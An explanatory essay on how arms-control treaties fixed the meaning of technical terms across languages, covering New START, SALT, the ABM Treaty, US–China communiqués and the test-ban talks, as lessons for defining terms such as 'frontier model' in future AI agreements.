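# Shared technical vocabulary for international AI safety agreements

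## How treaties fix the meaning of words in two languages

A shared technical vocabulary is a set of terms that the parties to an agreement understand in the same way in every language of the agreement. Arms-control negotiators have needed one since the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear weapons, and governments that want to make agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) need one now. Much of the knowledge of how to build one comes from the nuclear treaties and from a few diplomatic texts whose two language versions differed in meaning.

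In an arms agreement, the definition of a term determines what the parties may not have, what they must declare and what an inspector may look for. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. But Gottemoeller (2010), the chief US negotiator, explained in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Rose Gottemoeller at the ACA Annual Meeting* that a heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Bombers no longer stood on alert with weapons aboard, so a literal count on an ordinary day would have been zero, and the negotiators agreed on one instead. The 1,550 limit therefore applies to warheads as the treaty defines them, and a physical count of the weapons would give a different number.

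Declarations and inspections depend on the same definitions. Each side had to report the number, type and location of its forces under the treaty every six months, and could make 18 inspections a year, according to Gottemoeller and Miller (2010), in *Remarks at New START Treaty Discussion at the Brookings Institution*. Weapons outside the definitions were not reported. Jim Miller, who spoke for the Pentagon, was open about the American interest in this. A long-range missile with a conventional warhead would count if it flew a traditional trajectory, but the hypersonic glide vehicle then under study would not. In 2018 President Putin presented five new Russian weapons, and by Gottemoeller's account in the Carnegie Council's *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (2021), two of them fell under the limits and three did not. One of the two, the Avangard, is also a hypersonic glide vehicle. Russia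 had said that it would bring the Avangard under the treaty, which may have prevented an argument about whether the treaty's wording required it.

Similarly, if countries made a promise about "frontier models" (the most capable AI models of their time), whoever defined the term would decide which developers had something to report.

### The tools, from strongest to weakest

When a treaty leaves a term undefined, Article 31 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code for making and interpreting treaties, requires that the term be given its ordinary meaning in its context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The term takes a special meaning instead only if the evidence shows that the parties intended it.

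The surest evidence of what a treaty term means is a definitions article or annex in the treaty itself. START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991, had an annex of 124 defined terms. The terms are listed alphabetically in each language, so each English entry also carries the number of its Russian counterpart, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains. In New START, the definitions are the first of the protocol's ten parts, according to the outline in *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington think tank. The treaty proper fills only 17 pages of a thick volume, according to the moderator of the Brookings Institution's *Looking Forward on Nuclear Arms Control* (2010). The protocol and annexes make up the rest, and NTI's *New START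 Treaty* describes all of it as legally binding. A state cannot avoid a treaty definition by citing a different one in its own statutes, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars it from using domestic law to justify not performing a treaty.

Parties can also clarify a term through an agreed statement, a text that both sides accept alongside the treaty to say how they will read the term. New START's agreed statements form the ninth part of its protocol, so they are as binding as its definitions. An agreed statement usually settles one awkward case, whereas a definition applies wherever the word occurs. If an agreed statement is outside the treaty, it is still part of the context under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, provided all the parties made it in connection with the treaty's conclusion. Parties can also add agreements on interpretation years later,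 and a reader must take those into account too.

A unilateral statement is much weaker than an agreed one. It declares how one side reads a term, as the United States did over heavy missiles in the 1972 SALT agreements, but does not bind the other side. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a document made by one party counts as context for interpreting a treaty only if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* for New START, reproduced by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, places the unilateral statements last, after the annexes. Such statements can still do political damage. In *The "New START" Treaty*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Groves (2010) argued that a Russian statement on missile defence showed the two sides did not agree on what the treaty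 meant, so the Senate had nothing to consent to. That goes too far, since a treaty can survive a disagreement over one of its terms, but it shows why negotiators prefer to get the other side's acceptance in writing.

A glossary normally stands outside any treaty and binds nobody. It contains no promise that its definitions will govern. Ranking it below a unilateral statement is debatable, though, because a joint glossary, in which all sides accept the same definition or the same pair of equivalent terms, records their consent, which a unilateral statement does not. In a parallel glossary, each side gives its own definition.

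Negotiators can also deliberately leave a term undefined. Readers then give it its ordinary meaning and, if that is obscure, may consult the records of the negotiation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This is a reasonable choice when every available definition would prevent an agreement, though it postpones the dispute.

### One treaty, two authentic texts

Agreeing on terms is harder when a treaty is written in two languages. An authentic text is a language version that the parties have declared legally equal to the others, unlike a translation. Most US–Russian arms treaties have two authentic texts, and so do even the small follow-up agreements. For example, an agreement that the two New START commissioners signed in Geneva in February 2012 ends with a statement that the English and Russian texts are "equally authentic" (US Department of Defense, 2012).

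Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when a treaty is authenticated in two or more languages, each text has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails. The reader presumes that a term means the same in every text. If a comparison shows a difference, the reader first applies the usual methods of interpretation, which are ordinary meaning, context, purpose and, where needed, the negotiating record. If the difference remains, the reader adopts the meaning that "best reconciles the texts", having regard to the treaty's object and purpose.

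The International Law Commission, which drafted the rule, observed in its commentary in the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* that few treaties in several languages, apart from the very shortest, are free of discrepancies between the texts. It attributed these to the nature of the languages, lack of time, and the absence of a real meeting of minds. It insisted that in law there is still only one treaty with one set of terms. In the Mavrommatis case of 1924, an international court had held that where one text is wider than the other, the judge should take the narrower reading that fits both. The Commission declined to make that a general rule. It also declined to favour the clearer text or the language in which the parties had drafted.

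Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing that the text in one language prevails if the versions differ. Japan and Ethiopia did this in 1957, when they wrote a treaty in Japanese, Amharic and French and gave the French text priority. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting the other's language for the prevailing text.

Scholars doubt that Article 33 works well. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, calls the result a "mere veneer of certainty", and *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* proposes a three-step method because it finds so little practical guidance on the final step. Tribunals often prefer whichever text is clearer, or the language they know best, according to a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 37*. Three tribunals hearing separate claims against Turkmenistan under its investment treaty with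 Turkey had to compare the English and Russian versions of one clause. None of the arbitrators spoke Russian, and the tribunals reached three different conclusions. Arms-control treaties usually leave such questions to the parties, so there may be no tribunal to resolve differences that remain when the treaty is signed.

### Conforming

Before a treaty is signed, linguists and negotiators match its two language versions line by line, a process called "conforming". Joseph Mazza, then head of the State Department's translating division, described the American routine to Berdy for *The Art of Diplomatic Translation* (2011). One or two linguists compare the Russian and English versions side by side, word by word. They typically send any discrepancy back to the negotiators, who take it up with the other delegation. This usually takes several rounds. The United States does not sign until Mazza's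 office can certify "substantive conformity".

The important step is sending discrepancies back to the negotiators. A translator can fix clumsy phrasing, but a discrepancy may also reflect a disagreement that nobody noticed while each delegation was reading its own text, which only people with the authority to bargain can settle.

A former negotiator, reviewing Gottemoeller's memoir in the Arms Control Association's *Negotiating the New START Treaty*, wrote that it takes "immense work" to give the phrasing the same meaning in both languages. The New START talks continued after the signing on 8 April 2010. Gottemoeller (2010), in *Briefing on New START With the Russian Federation Via Teleconference*, said they ended in the third week of that month. The presidents had already signed the treaty and the protocol, so the remaining work was presumably on the technical annexes.

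Gottemoeller's remarks to the Arms Control Association also help explain how the two delegations finished New START in about a year, when START I had taken more than nine. The American side probably had as many Russian speakers as the Russian side had English speakers. Many on both sides had inspected each other's missile bases under START I, so they knew the objects as well as the words. Gottemoeller was promoting the treaty when she spoke, and presidential pressure surely helped the talks. Still, the delegations also inherited a vocabulary that earlier negotiators had matched across the two languages and that inspectors had used for 15 years. American and Chinese officials have no comparable shared vocabulary.

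### "Acknowledges" in 1972 and 1979

The best-known US–China mismatch in wording arose in a text that the American side never conformed (checked for the same meaning in both languages). The two governments issued a joint communiqué in Shanghai in 1972, during President Nixon's visit, and another to open diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, and both had to address Taiwan.

In the first communique, reproduced in the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013), the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese, on the mainland and on Taiwan, hold that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. It also "does not challenge that position". In the second, reproduced in English in the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Communique* (1979), the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. Both English texts use "acknowledges",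 but the Chinese verb changed from 认识到 (renshi dao) to 承认 (chengren).

To 认识到 something is to be aware of it. In the 1972 sentence, the speaker is aware that Chinese people hold a certain view, which commits the speaker to very little. 承认 is stronger. It can mean to admit or acknowledge, but it is also the usual verb for diplomatic recognition. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2023), a side-by-side edition in English and Chinese, uses 承认 where the English preamble has "recognizing". In the English text of the 1979 communiqué, the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" Beijing's position on Taiwan. A 1982 US paper released by the CIA sets out this contrast in consecutive sentences. The Chinese text loses the contrast because it uses 承认 for both verbs.

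Michel Oksenberg, the China specialist on the White House national security staff, explained how Washington missed the change of verb in a memorandum of 3 January 1979, *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (Oksenberg, 1979). In the hectic days before the announcement, he wrote, the White House worked entirely from the English text and never saw the Chinese. The US mission in Beijing had assured it that the translation posed no problems. According to a note by the State Department's historians, Stapleton Roy, a diplomat at the mission, discovered the change late on 15 December 1978, when he read a Chinese text received at the end of that day's meeting with Deng Xiaoping. The mission did not tell Washington. Chinese officials had given assurances that the choice of verb had no substantive significance, and several dictionaries at the mission supported this. The talks were secret,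 the announcement was imminent, and the negotiators had worked in English.

Oksenberg thought the mission's explanation was basically satisfactory, but he worried that linguists would notice, and he prepared three replies. The first was that both sides had worked from the English text. The second was that the United States had signed no documents and the English expressed its view. The third was that Beijing had used 承认 in its communiqué with Britain, whose English version also said "acknowledge".

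The reply about working from English is weaker than it looks, because the International Law Commission had refused to favour the language of drafting. The absence of a signature is a better point, since it means the rules on authentic texts don't apply to the communiqué. But that weakens China's reliance on the Chinese text as much as America's reliance on the English, and leaves each government with the version it likes. The British precedent shows that 承认 can stand for "acknowledge", but also that Beijing had already obtained the stronger verb once from a government that had chosen the weaker one. Chinese leaders also knew of the distinction. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) quotes a US record in which Premier Zhou Enlai says of the British wording, "Not recognize, but acknowledge", and adds that lawyers might see a slight difference.

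Each government has since relied on the verb in its own text. Clark recounts in *China-US recognition* that Washington maintained "acknowledges" did not amount to recognition and came close to "takes note of". In the published Chinese text, the United States 承认 the one-China position, which a Chinese reader will naturally take as recognition. But the object of the verb is China's position, which is not quite the same as Taiwan's status, so even the Chinese text gives Beijing less than those who read it most strongly suppose. The ambiguity probably made the communiqué easier for both governments to accept, but it would be much more of a problem in a text that specified what inspectors should count.

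### Where mismatches come from

The Chinese word chengren (承认) can mean either "acknowledge" or "recognise", so a drafter who uses it has not specified which is meant. Anquan (安全), which covers both safety and security, raises the same difficulty in talks about AI. Once someone notices the ambiguity, a definition or an added phrase can usually resolve it.

Conversely, a treaty may use two terms for one concept. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads is called the Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions in English and an agreement on reducing strategic offensive "potentials" in Russian, because the parties could not agree on a single name. Nobody doubted that it was one treaty, but a reader who meets two terms in the operative clauses will assume that they mean different things, and may build an argument on the difference. A statement that the terms are equivalent can prevent this.

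Translators can do least when both sides use the same word but their military or political doctrines give it different meanings. "Strategic stability" translates easily into Russian. When Miller said in 2010 that New START would strengthen it, he meant through inspections and equal limits, and he stressed that the treaty did not restrict American missile defences. Moscow tied stability to restraint in those defences. At the Brookings discussion Strobe Talbott, a former deputy secretary of state, recalled that in the 1960s it was the Americans who had to persuade the Soviets to limit defences along with offensive weapons. The term stayed the same as the doctrines changed, so a linguist comparing the two texts would have found no error to correct.

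## Heavy missiles and missile defence: US–Soviet terms that ended as numbers

The United States and the Soviet Union had already disagreed over the word "strategic" in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which they opened in 1969 to limit their long-range nuclear forces. Soviet negotiators wanted to count every weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That definition included American aircraft based in Europe but excluded Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States. American negotiators wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range, which excluded both the aircraft and the missiles.

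Each side's test followed from its military doctrine. Soviet planners cared about any weapon that could hit Soviet territory, wherever it was launched from. American planners saw the aircraft in Europe as helping to defend allies, who were within range of Soviet missiles that SALT would not limit.

The Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972, which froze US and Soviet missile launchers for up to five years, has "strategic" in its title but does not define it. In an agreed statement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), the delegations described launchers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as launchers for missiles that could fly farther than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. SALT II, which the two presidents signed in 1979 but the United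 States never ratified, puts that distance at 5,500 kilometres in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

The Soviet Union kept its view on record in a unilateral statement. On 17 May 1972, Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, said that the United States and its NATO allies could together have 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, including 41 American submarines with 656 launchers. If the allies built more, the Soviet Union would claim the right to do the same. Semenov also wanted later talks to deal with American submarine bases abroad. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, rejected the reasoning a week later, and both men repeated their positions on the day of signing.

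According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, American aircraft in Europe, known as forward-based systems, were still in dispute when the SALT II talks began. At Vladivostok in November 1974, the American and Soviet leaders agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 for ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. The ceiling used a list of weapons instead of a definition, and the list did not include forward-based aircraft.

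The list soon led to a dispute over whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, was a heavy one (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). This time Washington wanted to count an aircraft because of where it might be able to fly. The treaty names each side's existing heavy bombers but does not include the Backfire, and the two sides never agreed whether it was one. Instead, two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year (Federation of American Scientists, 1979). Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of the Soviet commitments.

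### "Heavy": a silo, a missile and a weight

The number of Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the first SALT talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The SS-9, the largest missile in the Soviet inventory, worried Washington most. Article II of the Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. The Aerospace Corporation describes this rule as an attempt to stop the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9. The agreement does not define "light" or "heavy".

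The American delegation failed to get an agreed definition, so on the day of signing it recorded its regret and announced its own. The United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then operational on either side. It proceeded "on the premise" that the Soviet side would take this into account, though the Soviet side did not promise to do so.

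Both sides did agree that modernisation would not "significantly" increase the dimensions of missile silos. Smith then stated that this meant growth of no more than 10–15 percent, and Semenov replied that the Soviet understanding was the same. A limit on silos suited the agreement's means of verification, which were each side's own "national technical means". These were chiefly satellites, which can photograph a silo but cannot weigh the missile inside.

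The figure left two gaps. First, the understanding did not specify whether a silo could grow in both width and depth. A silo 15 percent wider has 32 percent more volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32), but one that is also 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Second, and more seriously, the limit applied to silos, so a new missile could be much larger than the old one if it used more of the space in an unchanged silo.

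In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, which was considerably larger than the light missile it replaced, the SS-11. The SS-19 was heavy, or close to it, by the American definition. Only the United States had adopted that definition, so it could object to the missile but could not cite a violation. A US paper accompanying the SALT II draft of 13 November 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), still lists the heavy ICBM definition as unresolved, though negotiable.

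The negotiators eventually settled the matter by classing the missile that had caused it as light and using it as the upper limit for light missiles. Under Article II of SALT II, an ICBM is heavy if its launch weight or throw-weight is greater than that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed by the date of signature. Launch weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is roughly its useful load, meaning the warheads in their re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys. A common understanding identifies the heaviest light missile as the Soviet RS-18, which the Americans called the SS-19. The text gives both names because each side had been using its own.

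The United States thus gave up its complaint about the SS-19 in exchange for a ceiling, since any ICBM heavier than the SS-19 would now count as heavy. The treaty also barred both sides from deploying an ICBM heavier than the existing heavy ones. It capped the growth of a silo's volume at 32 percent, the increase that results from widening the silo by 15 percent. The negotiators had apparently converted the 1972 percentage into a limit on volume and ruled out the 52 percent reading.

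The SALT II definition did not state a weight. It used a particular missile, the Soviet SS-19, as the standard, and each side needed its own estimate of how much that missile weighed. START I supplied the figures in 1991. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* defines a heavy ICBM as one of a type in which any missile has a launch weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. Both figures come from the data that the Soviet Union declared for the SS-19, according to the official analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. The threshold was the same as in 1979, but both governments had now put its value in writing.

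The definition of "heavy" mattered because START I limited each side to 154 deployed heavy ICBMs, carrying no more than 1,540 warheads in total, and banned new heavy types, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two sides had taken 19 years to define the word by two weight thresholds, and the final definition is far more generous to the Soviet Union than the one the Americans had announced in 1972.

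### "Currently consisting of": the missile defence dispute of 1985

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day as the Interim Agreement. It let each side defend two small areas, later reduced to one, with fixed, land-based interceptors. Under Article V, neither side could "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

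Some of the treaty's terms had numbers from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records a limit on the "potential" of large phased-array radars, defined as mean emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres. The product could not exceed three million outside the places where the treaty allowed such radars. But the limit did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space or for verification, so an inspector who had measured a radar's power perfectly would still have needed to know its purpose to tell whether the limit applied.

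The ABM Treaty neither defined "develop" nor tied it to a number. In Senate hearings in 1972, American officials treated development as beginning with testing, which left laboratory research unrestricted. "Component" seemed clearer because Article II lists the components. It defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The treaty text published by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace organisation, defines interceptors as missiles that a country built and fielded for missile defence, or whose type it had "tested in an ABM mode".

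The list does not include lasers, which hardly mattered until 1983, when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences that might include lasers and particle beams in space. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of such weapons. *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986) describes a furious reaction and a meeting between the president and his divided advisers, after which the administration declared the new "broad" reading legally correct but said it would keep to the old "narrow" one for the time being.

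The administration wanted more freedom to test. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* complained that the narrow reading barred American scientists from testing space-based interceptors in space, or experimenting there with ways to tell warheads from decoys.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article II covers systems that both perform the defensive function and consist of the three listed components, so the ban in Article V does not apply to lasers. He placed lasers under Agreed Statement D, in which the two sides agreed that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" were created in the future, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement. In his view, the statement would seem to have no purpose if Article V already banned such systems. He also inferred from the word "created" that someone must have been free to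 develop them.

Irish, a law professor, thought that the treaty's text alone favoured the narrow reading, but that the text and Statement D together favoured the broad one. The negotiating history also seemed to Irish to support the broad reading. John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, had explained that the Americans added "currently consisting of" to make clear that the list was not closed. Irish found this hard to believe, because the ordinary word "including" would have made that clearer. Soviet negotiators had also refused a proposed American clause on "other devices". Irish argued that if the Soviets never accepted a ban on new technologies, neither side could hold the other to more than the minimum both had agreed to, a ban on deployment.

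The replies came from the treaty's negotiators and from the Senate, which had approved it. In *Policy versus the law*, Raymond Garthoff, a member of the 1972 delegation, presented the dispute as a conflict between what the administration wanted and what the law allowed. He also appealed to how both governments had behaved since 1972, in an article that the Congressional Record Index (1987) lists as "History Confirms the Traditional Meaning". That argument carries weight in treaty law, because the parties' later practice is evidence of what they meant. Irish had looked at the same history and found American officials less consistent than Garthoff did.

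Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, concluded in a series of studies published in 1987 that Sofaer's analysis was in serious error. One of his points, which is hard to answer, is that Statement D itself describes the future devices as "ABM systems" with "components", which Article V bans when they are mobile or in space. The statement also opens by referring to Article III, which covers fixed land-based sites. The treaty allowed development and testing of fixed systems, so it was natural to provide for the case where someone created a new one and wanted to deploy it. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, printed during the controversy, left out that opening clause, so its readers could not have seen the link to Article III.

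The narrow reading is the better one. "Currently" is a strange word to put in front of a closed list, and Sofaer's version needs an "and" that, as Irish concedes, is not in the text. Irish was also working without the classified record. Nixon's instructions to the delegation, released later, called for a ban on mobile systems whatever their technology. They show what Washington wanted but do not prove that Moscow agreed. Rhinelander admitted that the Americans never sought an agreed statement applying Article V to new technologies. A one-sentence statement to that effect in 1972 would probably have prevented the dispute.

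The Russian text might have helped, since it is as authentic as the English and anyone who found a genuine ambiguity in one should have checked the other. Irish mentions in a footnote that the article does not analyse the Russian text, and none of the arguments above depends on its wording. The closest to a Russian reading came from Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, who presumably knew the treaty in that language. He wrote in Pravda that Article V "absolutely unambiguously" banned these systems, whether they used existing or future technology. He was hardly neutral, and in 1972 the Soviet side had resisted limits on exotic weapons while the Americans pressed for them.

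Congress ended the argument in practice in late 1987, when it denied money for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The Senate then approved the next arms treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, on the condition that a president interpret a treaty as the executive and the Senate had both understood it at ratification. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the US government later repudiated the broad reading. A numerical threshold could not have settled this dispute, because it was about what kind of thing a laser is. Thresholds only work for things that the parties already agree to measure on the same scale.

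### Where theatre defence ends

The next dispute, over missile defence, did suit a numerical definition. The ABM Treaty did not limit theatre missile defences, which are defences against shorter-range missiles. But it barred both sides from giving those defences the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined neither "strategic ballistic missile" nor "in an ABM mode".

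In April 1972 the United States had issued a unilateral statement with examples of what it would consider such a test. The examples included firing an interceptor at a target that followed the flight path of a strategic missile, and firing one to an altitude that no air defence would need to reach. The same year, John Foster, a Pentagon official, gave the Senate figures of 2 kilometres per second for target speed and 40 kilometres for interception altitude. American officials used this "Foster box" to decide which tests needed a closer look. The two governments agreed on a definition in 1978, but its details remained classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's April 2000 report *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

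"Strategic" was harder to define. In 1972 both sides had understood it to mean the missiles that the Interim Agreement limited. The land-based ones had a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, but some of the Soviet submarines covered by the agreement carried the SS-N-5, which could fly only 1,400 kilometres. One could therefore argue that any missile that flew farther than the SS-N-5 was strategic. By the 1990s the SS-N-5 was no longer in service, but China had a theatre missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometres. Under this reading, an American defence against the CSS-2 might have broken the ABM Treaty.

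The United States opened talks in late 1993 by proposing that a defence should fall under the treaty only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. Speed is a reasonable substitute for range because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, and its speed when the engines stop largely determines how far it goes. The CSS-2 reportedly peaked at around 5 kilometres per second and modern strategic missiles at 7 or more, which left a convenient gap between them.

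Russia proposed a speed limit of 3 kilometres per second for the target and wanted the same limit on the interceptor. It also objected to the word "demonstrated", because a defence might work against Russian missiles even if nobody had ever tested it against one. The interceptor limit would have allowed the US Army's main new system, THAAD, which reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, but ruled out two Navy options that flew at 4 or more.

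Clinton and Yeltsin broke the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997. Their joint statement, in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), limits test targets for the faster systems to a speed of 5 kilometres per second and a range of 3,500 kilometres, the same limits the two sides had already agreed for slower systems. The formal texts, which added Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as parties, followed on 26 September and appear in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*. The parties would deem an interceptor not to be an ABM weapon if it never exceeded 3 kilometres per second in testing and its targets stayed within both limits, though the secret 1978 definition also remained in force.

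For faster interceptors, the parties agreed on the same target limits and banned basing them in space, but they did not agree that a system meeting those conditions was legal. Each government would judge its own, so the threshold of 3 kilometres per second settled the easy cases but not the ones that had caused the deadlock. Many people mistook the figure for a speed limit, and the Congressional Research Service had to explain that it only separated two sets of rules. The parties also promised to consult about the faster systems. The Clinton administration insisted that this gave Russia no veto, while some Russian observers thought both sides would have to approve a system before the United States could deploy it.

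The statements never took effect. They could enter into force only when all five states had ratified a separate memorandum on which countries had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union. By April 2000 the Clinton administration had not sent the package to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty itself. Better drafting would not have saved the agreement, because these opponents objected to any limit on missile defence. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

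### The case for and against numbers

When a treaty's Russian and English texts are equally authentic, a weight of 106,000 kilograms means the same in both, and neither side can stretch it as it might stretch "heavy" or "significantly". With a numerical limit, a government's engineers also know in advance what they may build. This is probably why the United States wanted figures in the 1990s, when its theatre defences were still in development and it hoped to avoid years of argument over each one.

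The figures had little science behind them. Negotiators mostly chose them to catch or protect particular weapons. Both START weights came from the SS-19. START I also treats a new bomber as heavy if its surface area, seen from above, exceeds 310 square metres, unless its owner can prove otherwise. According to the Federation of American Scientists analysis, this figure was meant to catch aircraft about the size of the Backfire. The treaty counts a cruise missile as air-launched only if, after 31 December 1986, it was tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber. The Americans chose that date because they had tested the Tomahawk, a naval missile, from an aircraft before then. A line both sides can accept is more useful than an elegant one, but these lines record bargains and are a poor guide to where danger begins.

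Such figures are also proxies. The term "heavy ICBM" used weight as a proxy for destructive power, much as some definitions of a frontier model use training compute, the total arithmetic used to train an AI model, as a proxy for ability. The two sides agreed to class the SS-19 as light, although the Soviet Union had tested it with several independently aimed warheads. The START negotiators supplemented weight with separate limits on warheads and on total throw-weight. That seems to me the right response to a poor proxy, though each additional limit needs its own definitions.

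Critics of numerical limits warn that engineers will design right up to them. The SS-19 is the best evidence for this, since the Soviet Union fielded a much bigger missile under a rule about silos. START I allowed the same thing on a smaller scale. It counted a missile as a "new type" if it differed from existing types in one of several ways, such as a 10 percent difference in launch weight, or a 21 percent increase in throw-weight together with a change in the length of the first stage. A designer could therefore add 20 percent to a missile's throw-weight and, with its other dimensions nearly unchanged, still have an existing type. SALT II had set a stricter margin of 5 percent. A tighter margin catches more real improvements but also more harmless modifications, and I know of no principled way to choose where to set it.

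Conversely, a government may stay well within a numerical limit if the other side might contest the measurement. Some members of Congress feared that the United States would hold its theatre defences well short of the 1997 lines to avoid long compliance disputes with Russia.

The hardest part of defining a term by a number is measuring it. SALT II relied on satellites, so negotiators often preferred differences that a camera could see. The Soviet Union was to alter 31 Myasishchev bombers used as tankers so that they visibly could not do a bomber's job. Every ICBM launcher in the Soviet areas of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk would count towards the limit on missiles with multiple warheads. Photographs do not show a missile's weight, so START I had to define launch weight as the maximum demonstrated in flight tests. It also banned each side from encrypting or jamming the data that its missiles broadcast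 during most tests.

A country could make a missile look weaker than it was by testing it with a light load. The State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol* therefore required the greatest throw-weight shown in tests of a new ICBM to be at least as much as the missile could, by calculation, carry 11,000 kilometres. Late in the negotiations, the two sides disagreed about how to calculate throw-weight for one Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-23. The Americans believed that its final stage released the warheads directly, while the Soviets insisted that a separate mechanism did, which called for a different calculation. At the last plenary session, on 29 July 1991, the United States accepted the Soviet figure but restated its own view of the missile and reserved the right to contest the throw-weight of any future missile of similar design.

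## Nuclear tests and chemical weapons: no definition, and definition by purpose

Negotiators could define "heavy" with a number because both sides accepted weight as the measure. Two treaties of the 1990s do not define their central terms with a number. Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids parties to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (*Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). No article defines a nuclear explosion in any of the treaty's six equally authentic texts, which include Chinese, English and Russian versions. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does define chemical weapons, but by the purpose for which someone holds a chemical.

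### Five governments, five thresholds

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The largest weapons yield millions of tonnes. Weapons laboratories also run experiments that release almost no energy, to check that ageing warheads are still safe and reliable. When talks on the treaty began in Geneva in January 1994, the five recognised nuclear powers disagreed widely about the yield at which a ban should start.

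*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by a campaigner who followed the talks from Geneva, gives the yields that each government wanted to exempt. The United States wanted 1.8 kilograms, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China declined to bargain over numbers, but other delegations understood that if there had to be a threshold, it would want about 500 tonnes, almost 280,000 times the American figure.

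The American figure came from a safety rule. A warhead passed if a sharp blow, from a bullet or a fall, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. The United States therefore regarded 1.8 kilograms as a margin of error around zero. France wanted a much higher limit because it had not yet perfected the computer simulations that would replace its tests.

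The five nuclear powers tried to agree privately on a list of "activities not prohibited", but each possible exemption suited some laboratories better than others, and they never agreed. The other delegations were losing patience, and in June 1995 the non-aligned states declared that permitting tests below any threshold would defeat the treaty's purpose. Two physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had shown that at yields of 100 to 200 tonnes, designers can study the fusion reactions that boost a modern warhead. A limit in that range would therefore have let the nuclear powers go on developing weapons. A permitted category would also have made the ban harder to police, because preparations for a small permitted explosion can look just like those for a forbidden one.

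A verbal definition worked no better than a numerical one. China asked for "strict, precise and clear-cut texts" because it feared that the more advanced powers would exploit any loophole. It proposed to ban every weapon test explosion that releases nuclear energy. India proposed to ban any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing or assembling nuclear material "by chemical explosive or other means". Johnson points out that India's text would have banned laser fusion experiments, which India wanted to pursue, while allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, which India said it opposed. India offered to revise the text, but the Western delegations did not take this up.

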